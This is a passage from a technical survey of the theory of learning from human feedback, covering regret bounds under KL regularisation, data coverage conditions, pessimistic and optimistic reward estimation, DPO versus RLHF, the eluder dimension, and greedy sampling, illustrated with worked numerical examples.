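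The same condition determines how many labels a learner needs. With n labels, the MSE is typically of order 1/n. The central inequality then gives regret of order 1/√n, so reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² labels. The quadratic bound gives regret of order 1/(τn), so about 1/(τε) labels are enough. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least the smaller of these two amounts, up to constants and a factor for the size of the reward class. The faster rate therefore applies only when ε is smaller than the temperature τ. Cumulative regret also changes from logarithmic to square-root growth as τ falls. This transition appears in the lower bounds of *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) and the simulations in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026).

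The fast rate also applies only to the regularised objective. If the best answer has probability p under the reference policy, plain regret can exceed regularised regret by as much as τ · log(1/p), the penalty for always giving that answer. For p = 1/10,000 and τ = 0.1, this is 0.92, nearly the whole range of rewards. Guaranteeing a plain regret of ε in this way requires τ to be no larger than about ε/log(1/p). Substituting that value into 1/(τε) gives log(1/p)/ε², which is no better than the slow rate, so a 1/ε bound on labels for the regularised objective does not guarantee finding the highest-reward policy that quickly.

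In problems with several steps, an action's later consequences also matter. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) handle this by replacing the best policy with the learned one, one step at a time. Each replacement is a one-step problem in which the optimal Q-value serves as the reward. If the estimated Q-values are never too low, regularised regret over H steps is at most H²/τ times the sum of the squared Bellman errors at the states and actions the learned policy visits. A Bellman error is the difference between an action's estimated value and the sum of its reward and the next state's estimated value.

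### The constant at low temperature

The midpoint policy in the quadratic bound is itself the optimum for a reward between 0 and 1, so the bounded-ratio lemma applies to it. With data from the reference policy,

regularised regret ≤ 1/(2τ) · exp(1/τ) · MSE

The constant in front of the MSE is 1.4 at τ = 1 and about 110,000 at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature, guaranteeing a regularised regret of at most 0.01 requires a typical reward error of about 0.0003 or less. In the A/B example at τ = 0.1, the bound is 7 and the actual regularised regret is 0.00019. The bound is much larger because it covers rewards that differ by the full range, whereas r̂ in the example rates A and B only 0.1 apart.

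The constant is even larger in Wu and colleagues' theorem for Bradley–Terry comparisons, which contains a factor of exp(2/τ). Suppose the reward class has a million candidates, one of them correct, the comparisons are between the reference policy's own answers, and the user accepts a 1% chance of failure. The theorem then guarantees a regularised regret of at most 0.01 after about 220,000 comparisons at τ = 1 and about 150 trillion at τ = 0.1. One factor of exp(1/τ) looks avoidable, because the proof needs to convert only one of the two answers from the midpoint policy to the reference policy. In simulations with six actions, the algorithm converged at temperatures of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but exp(1/τ) is at most about 20 at these temperatures, so the simulations don't test the difficult case of small τ.

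Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound indicating that some exponential growth is necessary when the data come only from the reference policy. For scored answers, it shows that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the best policy's coverage coefficient, for coefficients up to exp(1/(4τ)). That limit is about 12 at τ = 0.1, far below exp(10) ≈ 22,000, but it reaches about 70 billion at τ = 0.01.

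The χ² penalty, which grows with the squared deviation of π/π_ref from 1, avoids the exponential. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, its optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1 + 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, with the penalty set to half the χ² divergence, the A/B policy would give B about 0.1% of the time instead of 69%. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that regularised regret under such penalties depends on the MSE with no coverage coefficient. In their simulations, changing the coverage shifted the regret under a KL penalty but made little difference under a χ² penalty once the sample was large. But the stronger penalty restrains rare answers that are truly good as much as those whose reward r̂ overestimates.

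### Which policies the data must cover

Theorems differ in which policies they require the data to cover. The A/B example separates the three common conditions:

| Condition | What must be small | Value in the A/B example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | The coverage coefficient of the best policy | 1.0001 |
| All-policy coverage | The coverage coefficient of every policy under consideration | 10,000 |
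| Coverability | The all-policy coefficient under the best possible data distribution | 2 |

In the example, single-policy coverage is nearly perfect because the best policy always gives A, but it doesn't protect a policy that maximises r̂, since the error is on B. The quadratic bound has the same weakness, because the midpoint policy may favour answers that the best policy avoids. The 2024 analysis by Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore assumes all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove this requirement with a pessimistic r̂. If r̂ never overestimates an answer's reward, moving from r* towards r̂ shifts probability away from the answers whose rewards it underestimates most. The average squared error is therefore largest under the best policy, so covering that policy is enough. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*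 (2026) obtains the same 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage for the forward KL penalty, which averages the log-ratio over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's.

Coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies, not on the data. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is a lower bound on the all-policy coefficient of any data set. In the A/B example, the best distribution gives each answer half the data. The same error on B would then give an MSE of 0.32 instead of 0.000064, large enough to detect easily.

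At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) show in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that coverability equals the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, taken at the step where the sum is largest. The sum is small when different policies mostly reach the same states and actions. In a video game whose screen reflects a small number of underlying states, coverability is at most the number of those states times the number of actions, however many different screens are possible. For one-step problems with a KL penalty, the bounded-ratio lemma also caps coverability at exp(1/τ), even if the number of possible answers is huge.

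An agent that collects its own data can exploit coverability without knowing the ideal distribution. Xie and colleagues prove that the cumulative regret of a standard exploration algorithm over T rounds of H steps is of order H√(C_cov · T), up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the function class, where C_cov is the coverability. They assume that the class of value functions contains the result of every one-step update. Assuming only that some distribution covers the best policy adds nothing, because the distribution of that policy's own visits always does. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of coverability to rewards learned from a single score at the end of each episode. Its algorithm needs about C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, up to the complexity of the function classes, and C_cov does not depend on the class of reward functions.

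All three conditions treat every state and action as unrelated to the others, but a reward model can generalise. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead measure how far two candidate rewards can differ on one answer when they nearly agree on the data:

D² = max over (s, a), r₁ and r₂ of ( r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) )² / E_μ[ (r₁ − r₂)² ]

If both r̂ and r* belong to the class, the squared error on any single answer is at most D² times the MSE. When the class can assign A and B any rewards independently, D² is 10,000 in the example, the same as the all-policy coefficient. When rewards are linear in d known features, D² is of order d with suitable data, even with infinitely many answers, because the weights learned from common answers also determine the rewards of rare ones. Without realizability, this bound can fail. If B's true reward does not fit the linear function that holds for the other answers,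 r̂ can stay wrong on B however many copies of those answers the data contain.

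## Fitting the reward once, then optimising the policy

When the comparisons are fixed in advance, the learner cannot collect more labels for an answer that turns out to matter. Algorithms with guarantees for this setting mostly follow three steps:

1. Fit r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of reward functions that explain the comparisons nearly as well as r̂ does.
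3. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable reward in the set.

The standard RLHF pipeline skips the second step and optimises the policy for r̂ alone. Much of the theory concerns when that is safe.

### The confidence set for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse rewards that are linear in d known features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). In a language model, φ could be the output of the last hidden layer, so that fitting the reward means training one new layer on top. Given n Bradley–Terry comparisons, the maximum likelihood weights ŵ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

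‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ f, where f = c · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

Here c is a universal constant, and the norm weights errors by the matrix Σ + λI. The other terms work as follows:

- Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the difference in features between the two answers in comparison i. When λ is zero, the squared norm is the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on the data. The bound is therefore tight in directions that the comparisons often test and loose in the others.
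- d + log(1/δ) is the cost of fitting more weights and of demanding more confidence.
- γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that the class allows. If the largest difference is D, then γ = 1/(2 + exp(D) + exp(−D)), which is 0.20 for D = 1 and 0.0066 for D = 5. Raters prefer the better answer 98.2% of the time at a difference of 4 and 99.3% at 5, so their labels barely distinguish the two. Going from D = 1 to D = 5 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by almost 900.
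- B limits the length of w, and λ is a small constant that keeps the set bounded in directions that no comparison tests. Setting λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²B²n) makes the two terms under the root equal.

Labellers often rank K answers at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward to those pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the reward estimated this way also converges, although maximising the likelihood of whole rankings gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples.

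For a policy π with average features φ_π, the lowest value in the confidence set has a closed form:

J_low(π) = (φ_π − v) · ŵ − width(π), where width(π) = f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖

The width penalises policies whose answers have features that the comparisons rarely tested. The fixed vector v is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them reveals nothing about how the first feature affects reward, because they share it. With v = 0, the penalty on the first answer grows without limit as λ shrinks, but with v = (1, 0) it never exceeds f.

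The guarantee for the pessimistic policy π̂, which maximises J_low, takes one line. Measure all values relative to v. If the confidence set contains w*, then

J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2 · width(π*)

The first inequality holds because J_low is a minimum over a set that includes the true reward, and the second because π̂ maximises J_low. The third holds because J(π*) and J_low(π*) both lie within one width of the estimate. Regret is therefore at most twice the width for the best policy, however poor the estimates are for other policies. If the comparisons cover the best policy's features, this bound shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n) in the worst case.

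### An accurate reward with a bad greedy policy

The argument does not hold without the width penalty. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which the policy that maximises r̂ has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as 1/√n.

This can happen with just three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose that n − 1 of the n comparisons are between a and b, and the last is between b and c. Half the time, c wins that comparison, and maximum likelihood then places its reward as far above b's as the reward class allows, say 3. The greedy policy then chooses c, whose true reward is 1 lower than a's. Its expected regret is about 0.5 however large n is, although overestimating c adds only 9/n to the mean squared error. The failure requires c to stay rare as n grows. If c appeared in a fixed share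 of the comparisons, the greedy policy would eventually choose a.

The running example with answers A and B behaves similarly. B makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data and has a true mean of 0.2. Suppose raters give 20,000 scores of 0 or 1, of which two are for B, and both happen to be 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m such scores lies within √(log(2/0.05)/(2m)) of the true mean with probability at least 95%:

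| Answer | Scores | Average score | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19,998 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The greedy policy picks B, and the pessimistic policy picks A. But the pessimistic policy does worse when the rare answer is good. If B deserved a 1 every time, its lower bound would pass A's only after B had appeared about 180 times, which would take 1.8 million scores in all. Until then, the pessimistic policy would lose 0.1 on every answer.

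### General reward classes

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the linear model with any class that contains r*. Their confidence set holds every reward whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum, with ζ of order log(N/δ) for a class of effective size N. Their algorithm then maximises a policy's worst-case advantage over a reference distribution, such as the behaviour in the data. Against any target policy, its regret is at most of order

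(C/γ) · √( log(N/δ)/n )

where C measures how well the comparisons cover the difference between the target and the reference distribution. If the two coincide, C is zero, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is no worse than the reference behaviour.

In this setting, raters compare whole trajectories, which makes coverage much harder to obtain. If the target policy visits each step's states and actions up to twice as often as they appear in the data, it can produce a complete 20-step trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough. For some data distributions, regret stays above a constant however many comparisons raters provide, because each label depends only on the trajectories' total rewards and doesn't show which steps earned them.

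Fitting the reward is also harder to analyse when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards includes an error term that does not vanish with more data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term, provided that the parameters lie in a small enough region and the reward's gradients vary in every parameter direction across the comparisons. The second condition fails whenever the model has more parameters than there are comparisons, as is usual for language models. The learned reward may still be accurate in that case, since many parameter settings can represent the same function.

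The third step is computationally hard for general classes because it requires searching the whole confidence set for each candidate policy's worst reward. Zhan and colleagues suggest turning the constraint into a penalty.

### A supervised loss as the pessimistic term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, take the penalty approach and end up with a loss that is easy to implement. Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and let π_base be a baseline, such as the distribution of preferred answers in the data. Their policy maximises

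min over r of { η · ( E_π[ r ] − E_base[ r ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }

The minimum picks out a reward that fits the comparisons but gives π a low value relative to the baseline, and η sets how much the low value counts. If the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, the best policy for each r is the closed-form optimum π_r, which satisfies

r(s, a) = τ log( π_r(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + τ log Z(s)

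Substituting this into the bracket cancels log Z(s) and leaves −τ · E_base[ log(π_r/π_ref) ]. Up to a constant, this is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's answers. In L(r), log Z(s) also cancels, because both answers share a prompt:

L = −average of log σ( τ log( π_r(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) − τ log( π_r(b | s)/π_ref(b | s) ) ), where a is the preferred answer

This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in 2023 that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The pessimistic objective is therefore the DPO loss plus ητ times a supervised loss.

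Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three answers worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the second answer has probability zero, regardless of how the policy divides the rest, so the policy can put half its probability on the worst answer. Adding the supervised loss on the preferred answer moves all the probability to the best one.

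For rewards between 0 and R, and with η and τ both shrinking as 1/√n, they prove that plain regret against any covered policy is of order 1/√n. The bound contains a factor of (1 + exp(R))², which is about 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. Swapping the maximum and the minimum requires a condition that holds for convex reward classes, such as linear ones. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, so the theorem does not strictly cover the 7-billion-parameter models on which the method beat DPO in their experiments.

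### When KL regularisation makes the plain estimate enough

All the regret bounds above shrink as 1/√n, so reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² labels. For the KL-regularised objective, about 1/ε labels are enough with either the pessimistic estimate of Zhao and colleagues or the plain one of Wu and colleagues.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the boundary between the two rates for problems with S prompts, A answers and n scores. Their algorithm subtracts a margin from each answer's average score, as in the Hoeffding example, and applies the closed-form optimum to the result. If C is the coverage coefficient of the best regularised policy, regularised regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

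- SAC/(τn) when the temperature τ is above √(SAC/n)
- √(SAC/n) when it is below

There is a proof that no algorithm does better in the worst case. With a strong penalty, the learner has to estimate every answer's reward, and the squared errors add up. With a weak penalty, the problem approaches ordinary reward maximisation, where the hard part is telling good answers from slightly worse ones.

In the A/B example, S = 1, A = 2, C ≈ 1 and n = 20,000, so the boundary is near τ = 0.01. The plain policy also switches from A to B at about that temperature, but the match is partly luck because the formula ignores constants. At τ = 0.1, the plain estimate loses so little that pessimism can barely reduce the loss. At τ = 0.01, the plain policy mostly gives B, and using the lower bounds as rewards divides the odds of B by exp(85).

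The plain estimate is therefore a reasonable choice when the goal is to maximise the regularised objective and the temperature is well above the likely reward error. It also avoids searching a confidence set. But the faster rate does not help when the goal is true reward alone, and the exp(2/τ) factor in Wu and colleagues' bound makes their guarantee weak at low temperatures. A pessimistic method is safer at low temperatures if the data cover a good policy but contain rare answers with uncertain rewards.

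| Result | Performance measure | Labels for accuracy ε | What the data must cover | Pessimistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | True reward | 1/ε² | The best policy's features | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | True reward | 1/ε² | The target policy's trajectories | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | True reward | 1/ε² | The target policy's answers | Yes, through a supervised loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | Regularised objective | 1/(τε) for small ε | The best regularised policy | Yes |
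| Wu and colleagues | Regularised objective | exp(2/τ)/(τε) | The reference policy | No |

### Error from the policy stage

These theorems assume that the optimiser finds the exact optimum. In the pessimistic argument, stopping ε_opt short of the maximum of J_low simply adds ε_opt to the regret bound. The KL-regularised case is less simple. Let π̂ be the exact optimum for r̂, and let π fall short of it by ε_opt under r̂. Then

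regret(π) = regret(π̂) + ε_opt + ( E_π[ r̂ − r* ] − E_π̂[ r̂ − r* ] )

where regret means regularised regret. The last bracket is negative if π gives overrated answers less often than π̂ does, so imperfect optimisation can help. In the A/B example at τ = 0.01, the untrained reference policy falls 0.012 short of the optimum under r̂, but its regularised regret is only 0.00007, compared with 0.54 for the exact optimum.

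*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the optimisation error when rewards are linear and policies are log-linear (the log-probability of an answer is linear in its features, up to normalisation). Fitting the reward by gradient descent leaves an error of order (1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t steps. Optimising the policy with a variant of the natural policy gradient then leaves an error of order exp(−t)/τ after t steps. With n = 20,000 and τ = 0.01, reducing the first bound a hundredfold takes about 92,000 steps, while the second falls from 100 to 0.01 in about nine.

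For DPO, the bound is (1/τ)(1 − τ/n)ᵗ, and the same hundredfold reduction takes about 9 million steps. The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which every stationary point is a global optimum. The DPO loss satisfies this condition in this log-linear setting, but that does not guarantee convergence for neural networks.

### Comparison with direct preference optimisation

With exact optimisation and realizable rewards, Nika and colleagues bound the plain regret of the two methods, leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, by

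- RLHF: τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n)
- DPO: τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(τn)

where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward features and policy features. RLHF can remove the first term by setting τ to zero. DPO can't, because its second term would blow up. Its best choice is τ of order √(d_P/n), which makes the total of order √(d_P/n). RLHF therefore has the better bound when the reward is simpler than the policy. With 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

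At a fixed temperature, DPO's 1/n term eventually falls below RLHF's 1/√n term, so Nika and colleagues suggest that DPO does better with enough data. Later fast-rate results undercut this conclusion, because RLHF also reaches the 1/n rate. The quadratic bound applies to the RLHF policy too and gives regularised regret of order d_R/(τn), up to coverage.

The comparison changes when the model classes are wrong. If no linear reward matches r*, RLHF's bound gains a constant term, proportional to the mismatch, that more data cannot remove. DPO's bound gains τ times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true regularised optimum. Nika and colleagues argue that lowering the temperature τ can remove this term, but this works only if the policy class contains policies that are nearly optimal under r*, because the term equals the amount by which the best log-linear policy falls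 short of the regularised optimum.

With unlimited comparisons covering all answers, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward class contains r* but the policy class is too small to contain the regularised optimum, because RLHF finds the best regularised policy in the class. With the same data, if the policy class contains the regularised optimum but the reward class is too small to contain r*, DPO recovers that optimum and so does at least as well as RLHF.

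The reward and policy classes can also match, so that each reward corresponds to one policy through the closed form. RLHF and DPO then fit the same likelihood and return the same policy, even if both classes are misspecified. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) shows that online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can outperform both in this case.

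With limited data, fitting a separate reward model can help even if DPO could represent the right policy. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which the true reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few of the available features. In this problem, RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to recover an effective reward model.

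## Refitting the reward on data the policy collects

Refitting r̂ between rounds of policy optimisation can correct mistakes that a fixed data set would leave in place, because people compare new answers from each policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025) note in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that developers have used this loop in training the Claude and Llama language models.

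The loop does not ensure that the learner tries answers whose reward it doesn't know. If the policy rarely gives the best answer, raters rarely see it, and the learned reward for that answer can stay too low for many rounds. Whether the loop reaches a good policy therefore depends on how the learner explores.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner acts on the highest rewards that the data still allow, which is the reverse of pessimism. In the A/B example, B has only two scores, both lucky, so its upper bound is higher than A's and an optimistic learner gives B. B's true mean is 0.2, so new scores quickly pull its average down, and after about six more tries its upper bound typically falls below A's. Each try earns 0.7 less than A on average, for a total loss of about 4. If B's true score had been 1 every time, the learner would have kept giving it and lost nothing.

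This works more generally because, by the central inequality, a learner whose estimate is never below r* loses reward only by overestimating the reward of what its own policy visits. The learner also collects its data on those visits, so it soon gets evidence against any error that loses it much reward. Total regret then depends on how many times the learner can visit somewhere unfamiliar and be wrong about the reward there.

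### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension puts a number on this. Take a class of reward functions and the points (sᵢ, aᵢ) visited so far. The uncertainty U at a new point is large if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the old points but differ on the new one:

U² = max over r₁, r₂ of ( r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) )² / ( 1 + Σᵢ ( r₁(sᵢ, aᵢ) − r₂(sᵢ, aᵢ) )² )

The eluder dimension over T rounds is the largest total of min(1, U²) that any sequence of T points can produce. Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* as the number of times new data can "surprise" the model.

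If a prompt has K unrelated answers with rewards between 0 and 1, U² is 1 on the first visit to an answer, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. The total is about K · log(T/K), and for ten answers and a million rounds it comes to 121. If rewards are linear in d features, the total is of order d · log T however many answers there are. But some simple-looking classes have a very large eluder dimension. If exactly one of N answers is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, each failed try rules out only one candidate, so the eluder dimension is about N.

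### Fitting first and planning second

Optimism about the policy's value is not enough if the learner has already settled on a reward function. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem in which the learner sees only the total reward of each trajectory. The first action makes no difference. The second is either a₁ or a₂, and the learner considers two reward functions, of which R¹ is the true one:

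| Reward function | First step | Second step, a₁ | Second step, a₂ | Total with a₁ | Total with a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R¹ (true) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| R² | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

R¹ and R² both predict 0.39 for every trajectory that ends in a₂. As long as the learner takes only a₂, they fit the data equally well, however much data it collects and whether or not the totals are noisy. Suppose that the fitting step always chooses R² when the two are tied.

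The learner then plans with GOLF, a standard optimistic algorithm. GOLF keeps every candidate Q-function whose accumulated squared Bellman errors are below a threshold, and follows the one that gives the starting state the highest value. Here it has four candidates. The errors below are for one trajectory ending in a₂, with R² supplying the rewards:

| Candidate | Value at the start | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Squared error per trajectory | Second action |
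|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q¹ (true) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | a₁ |
| Q² | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | a₁ |
| Q³ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 | a₂ |
| Q⁴ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0 | a₂ |

Q¹ is correct, but it appears inaccurate under R², with a Bellman error of 0.20 at both steps. It assigns the start a value of 0.40, but R² gives a reward of 0 for the first step and Q¹'s highest value at the second step is 0.20. At the second step, Q¹ assigns a₂ a value of 0.19, but R² gives it a reward of 0.39.

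At first all four candidates are below the threshold, so GOLF follows Q³, which has the highest starting value (0.59), and takes a₂. The errors of Q³ accumulate no faster than those of Q¹ or Q², so by the time the data rule out Q³, they have also ruled out Q¹ and Q². Only Q⁴ is left, and following it also means taking a₂. The learner therefore never tries a₁, the only action that would expose R², and loses 0.01 in every episode.

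The result is a worst case because it requires the tie to be broken in favor of R² every time. A fixed tie-breaking rule can do this, but random tie-breaking would eventually select R¹ after the data had ruled out Q³. Q¹ would then have no error, and the learner would take a₁.

### Choosing the reward and the value function together

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the reward function R and the Q-function f jointly. Their algorithm picks the pair that maximises

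λ · (value of f at the start) − (squared Bellman errors of f under R) − (squared errors of R on the observed totals)

where λ sets the strength of the optimism. After n trajectories ending in a₂, the leading pairs score as follows:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Q³ with either reward | 0.59λ − 0.04n |
| Q¹ with R¹ | 0.40λ |
| Q⁴ with R² | 0.39λ |

Q³ has the highest score at first, but Q¹ with R¹ overtakes it once n exceeds 4.75λ. Q¹ with R¹ and Q⁴ with R² both fit the data perfectly, and optimism favours Q¹ with R¹ because it has the higher value, 0.40. The learner takes a₁ and receives 0.40, whereas R² predicted 0.38, so the result is evidence against R².

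If R² had been the true reward, the same learner would still have tried a₁. Each try would have added 0.02² = 0.0004 to the error of R¹, and the learner would have returned to a₂ after about 25λ tries, having lost 0.01 on each. Its total loss from this wrong guess is limited, whereas the learner that fits first can repeat its mistake forever.

The general theorem is the coverability bound mentioned earlier: after about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes, where d measures the size of the function classes, the returned policy has a true regret of at most ε with high probability. The theorem assumes that:

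- the classes contain the true reward and the optimal Q-function;
- an auxiliary class contains the result of every one-step Bellman update, for every candidate reward and Q-function;
- the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1.

If the classes are only accurate to within ε_app, the regret bound grows by about C_cov · H² · ε_app. With a coverability C_cov of 100 and H = 10 steps, an approximation error of 0.0001 is enough to make the bound useless. The guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from all those used in training, not to the last one.

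Maximising the joint score is hard in large problems, partly because evaluating the Bellman errors involves another optimisation. Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions, where the reward of a step equals its Q-value minus the value of the next state. The learner can therefore fit Q-functions directly to the observed totals, without a reward class or the auxiliary class, but the bound grows with H⁴ instead of H³. A third algorithm learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons of each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Its bound depends on C_cov, H and ε in the same way as the bound in the main theorem.

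### Totals can hide what individual steps reveal

Feedback on whole trajectories can still be exponentially less informative than feedback on each step. Chen and colleagues show this with another two-step problem. The learner picks one of N directions in d-dimensional space, and its choice becomes the next state. The rewards depend on a hidden direction. If x is the cosine of the angle between the chosen and hidden directions, they are

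- first step: ⅓ · ( 1 + x + max(0, x − b) )
- second step: ⅓ · ( 1 − x )

The threshold b is high enough that only the hidden direction exceeds it. With per-step rewards, the second step reveals x, so the learner knows how close each guess was and needs only about d²/ε² episodes. If the learner sees only the total reward, x cancels. With b = 2/3, every wrong guess then has an expected total of 2/3 and the right one 7/9, so the learner has to try the directions more or less one by one. The number of directions can grow exponentially with d, and at d = 100 the construction allows more than 600 million.

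The positive theorem still holds here, but its bound is just as large. Each direction leads to a different state, so coverability is at least N. The per-step problem is easy because the learner can generalise between directions, which it can't do when it sees only the total reward.

### Logarithmic regret with a KL penalty

For ordinary reward maximisation, optimistic algorithms typically have cumulative regret of order √T over T rounds. A KL penalty can reduce this to log T, provided that regret is also measured on the regularised objective. Zhao and colleagues prove this for an algorithm that learns from scores. Each round, it fits r̂ by least squares and adds a bonus proportional to the uncertainty U, capped at 1. It then samples an answer from the closed-form optimum for the sum. With N candidate reward functions and eluder dimension d, the cumulative regularised regret is at most of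 order

(d/τ) · log(NT)

The improvement comes from the quadratic bound on regularised regret. If the typical reward error after t rounds is 1/√t, then over a million rounds the errors add up to about 2,000, but their squares add up to only about 14.

The bonus also removes the need for the data to cover other policies. The argument mirrors the one for pessimism. If the optimistic reward is never below r*, the average squared error is largest under the learner's own policy, which generates the data. For problems with H steps, Zhao and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra factor of H², assuming that the function class contains the result of every Bellman update.

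### Why greedy sampling works here

Greedy sampling leaves out the bonus and uses the closed-form optimum for r̂ itself. The name is a little misleading, because the policy still draws its answers at random. Wu and colleagues prove that its cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

exp(1/τ) · d · log(NT)

for Bradley–Terry comparisons. Their regret counts only the learned policy, not the reference answer that raters see beside each of its answers.

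By the bounded-ratio lemma, a policy of this form gives every answer at least exp(−1/τ) times as often as the reference policy does. An answer whose reward is underestimated therefore keeps appearing in the data until the learner corrects the estimate. The learner in the counterexample lacked this protection because its policy always took the action with the highest value, so a₁ had zero probability.

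Adding a KL penalty to that example removes the trap. Suppose the reference policy chooses a₁ and a₂ equally often and τ is 0.1. Under R², a₁ is only 0.01 worse than a₂, so the learner still takes it 47.5% of the time. The average reward on these trajectories is 0.40 instead of the 0.38 that R² predicts, so R² soon fits the data worse than R¹. At τ = 0.001, the learner would take a₁ only once in about 22,000 trajectories, so it would take much longer to escape.

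The exponential factor reflects this kind of delay. Suppose a common answer has reward 0.5, a rare one has reward either 0 or 1, the reference policy gives the rare answer with probability 0.67%, and τ = 0.1. If the rare answer's true reward is 1 but r̂ estimates it as 0, the greedy policy gives that answer about once in 22,000 rounds. Each round until then adds about 0.07 to the regularised regret, for a total of about 1,500. An optimistic algorithm would start with an estimate of 1, give the rare answer half the time, and observe its reward within a few rounds. Wu and colleagues' algorithm would observe it in about 150 rounds, because it also draws one answer per round from the reference policy.

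Without deliberate exploration, some exponential dependence on 1/τ may be unavoidable. According to Li and colleagues, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that learners that explore only through the policy's randomness can need a number of samples exponential in 1/τ. In Wu and colleagues' simulations at τ = 1, where the exponential factor is small, greedy sampling and optimism converged at nearly the same rate, though greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative regret.

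Greedy sampling also has an advantage over optimism. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a bound that does not contain the eluder dimension. For scored answers, cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

(1/τ) · exp(2/τ) · log T · log(NT)

Any two policies of the closed form assign probabilities to each answer that differ by a factor of at most exp(2/τ), so data from every past round cover the next policy. The average squared error after t rounds is therefore at most of order exp(2/τ)/t, up to logarithmic factors, and summing 1/t over rounds gives the logarithm.

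Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and optimism when it is weak. For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d · log T, so, ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when d exceeds exp(2/τ). That threshold is about 7 features at τ = 1, 55 at τ = 0.5, and 485 million at τ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, and the algorithms' actual regret may be much closer.

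### What logarithmic regret leaves out

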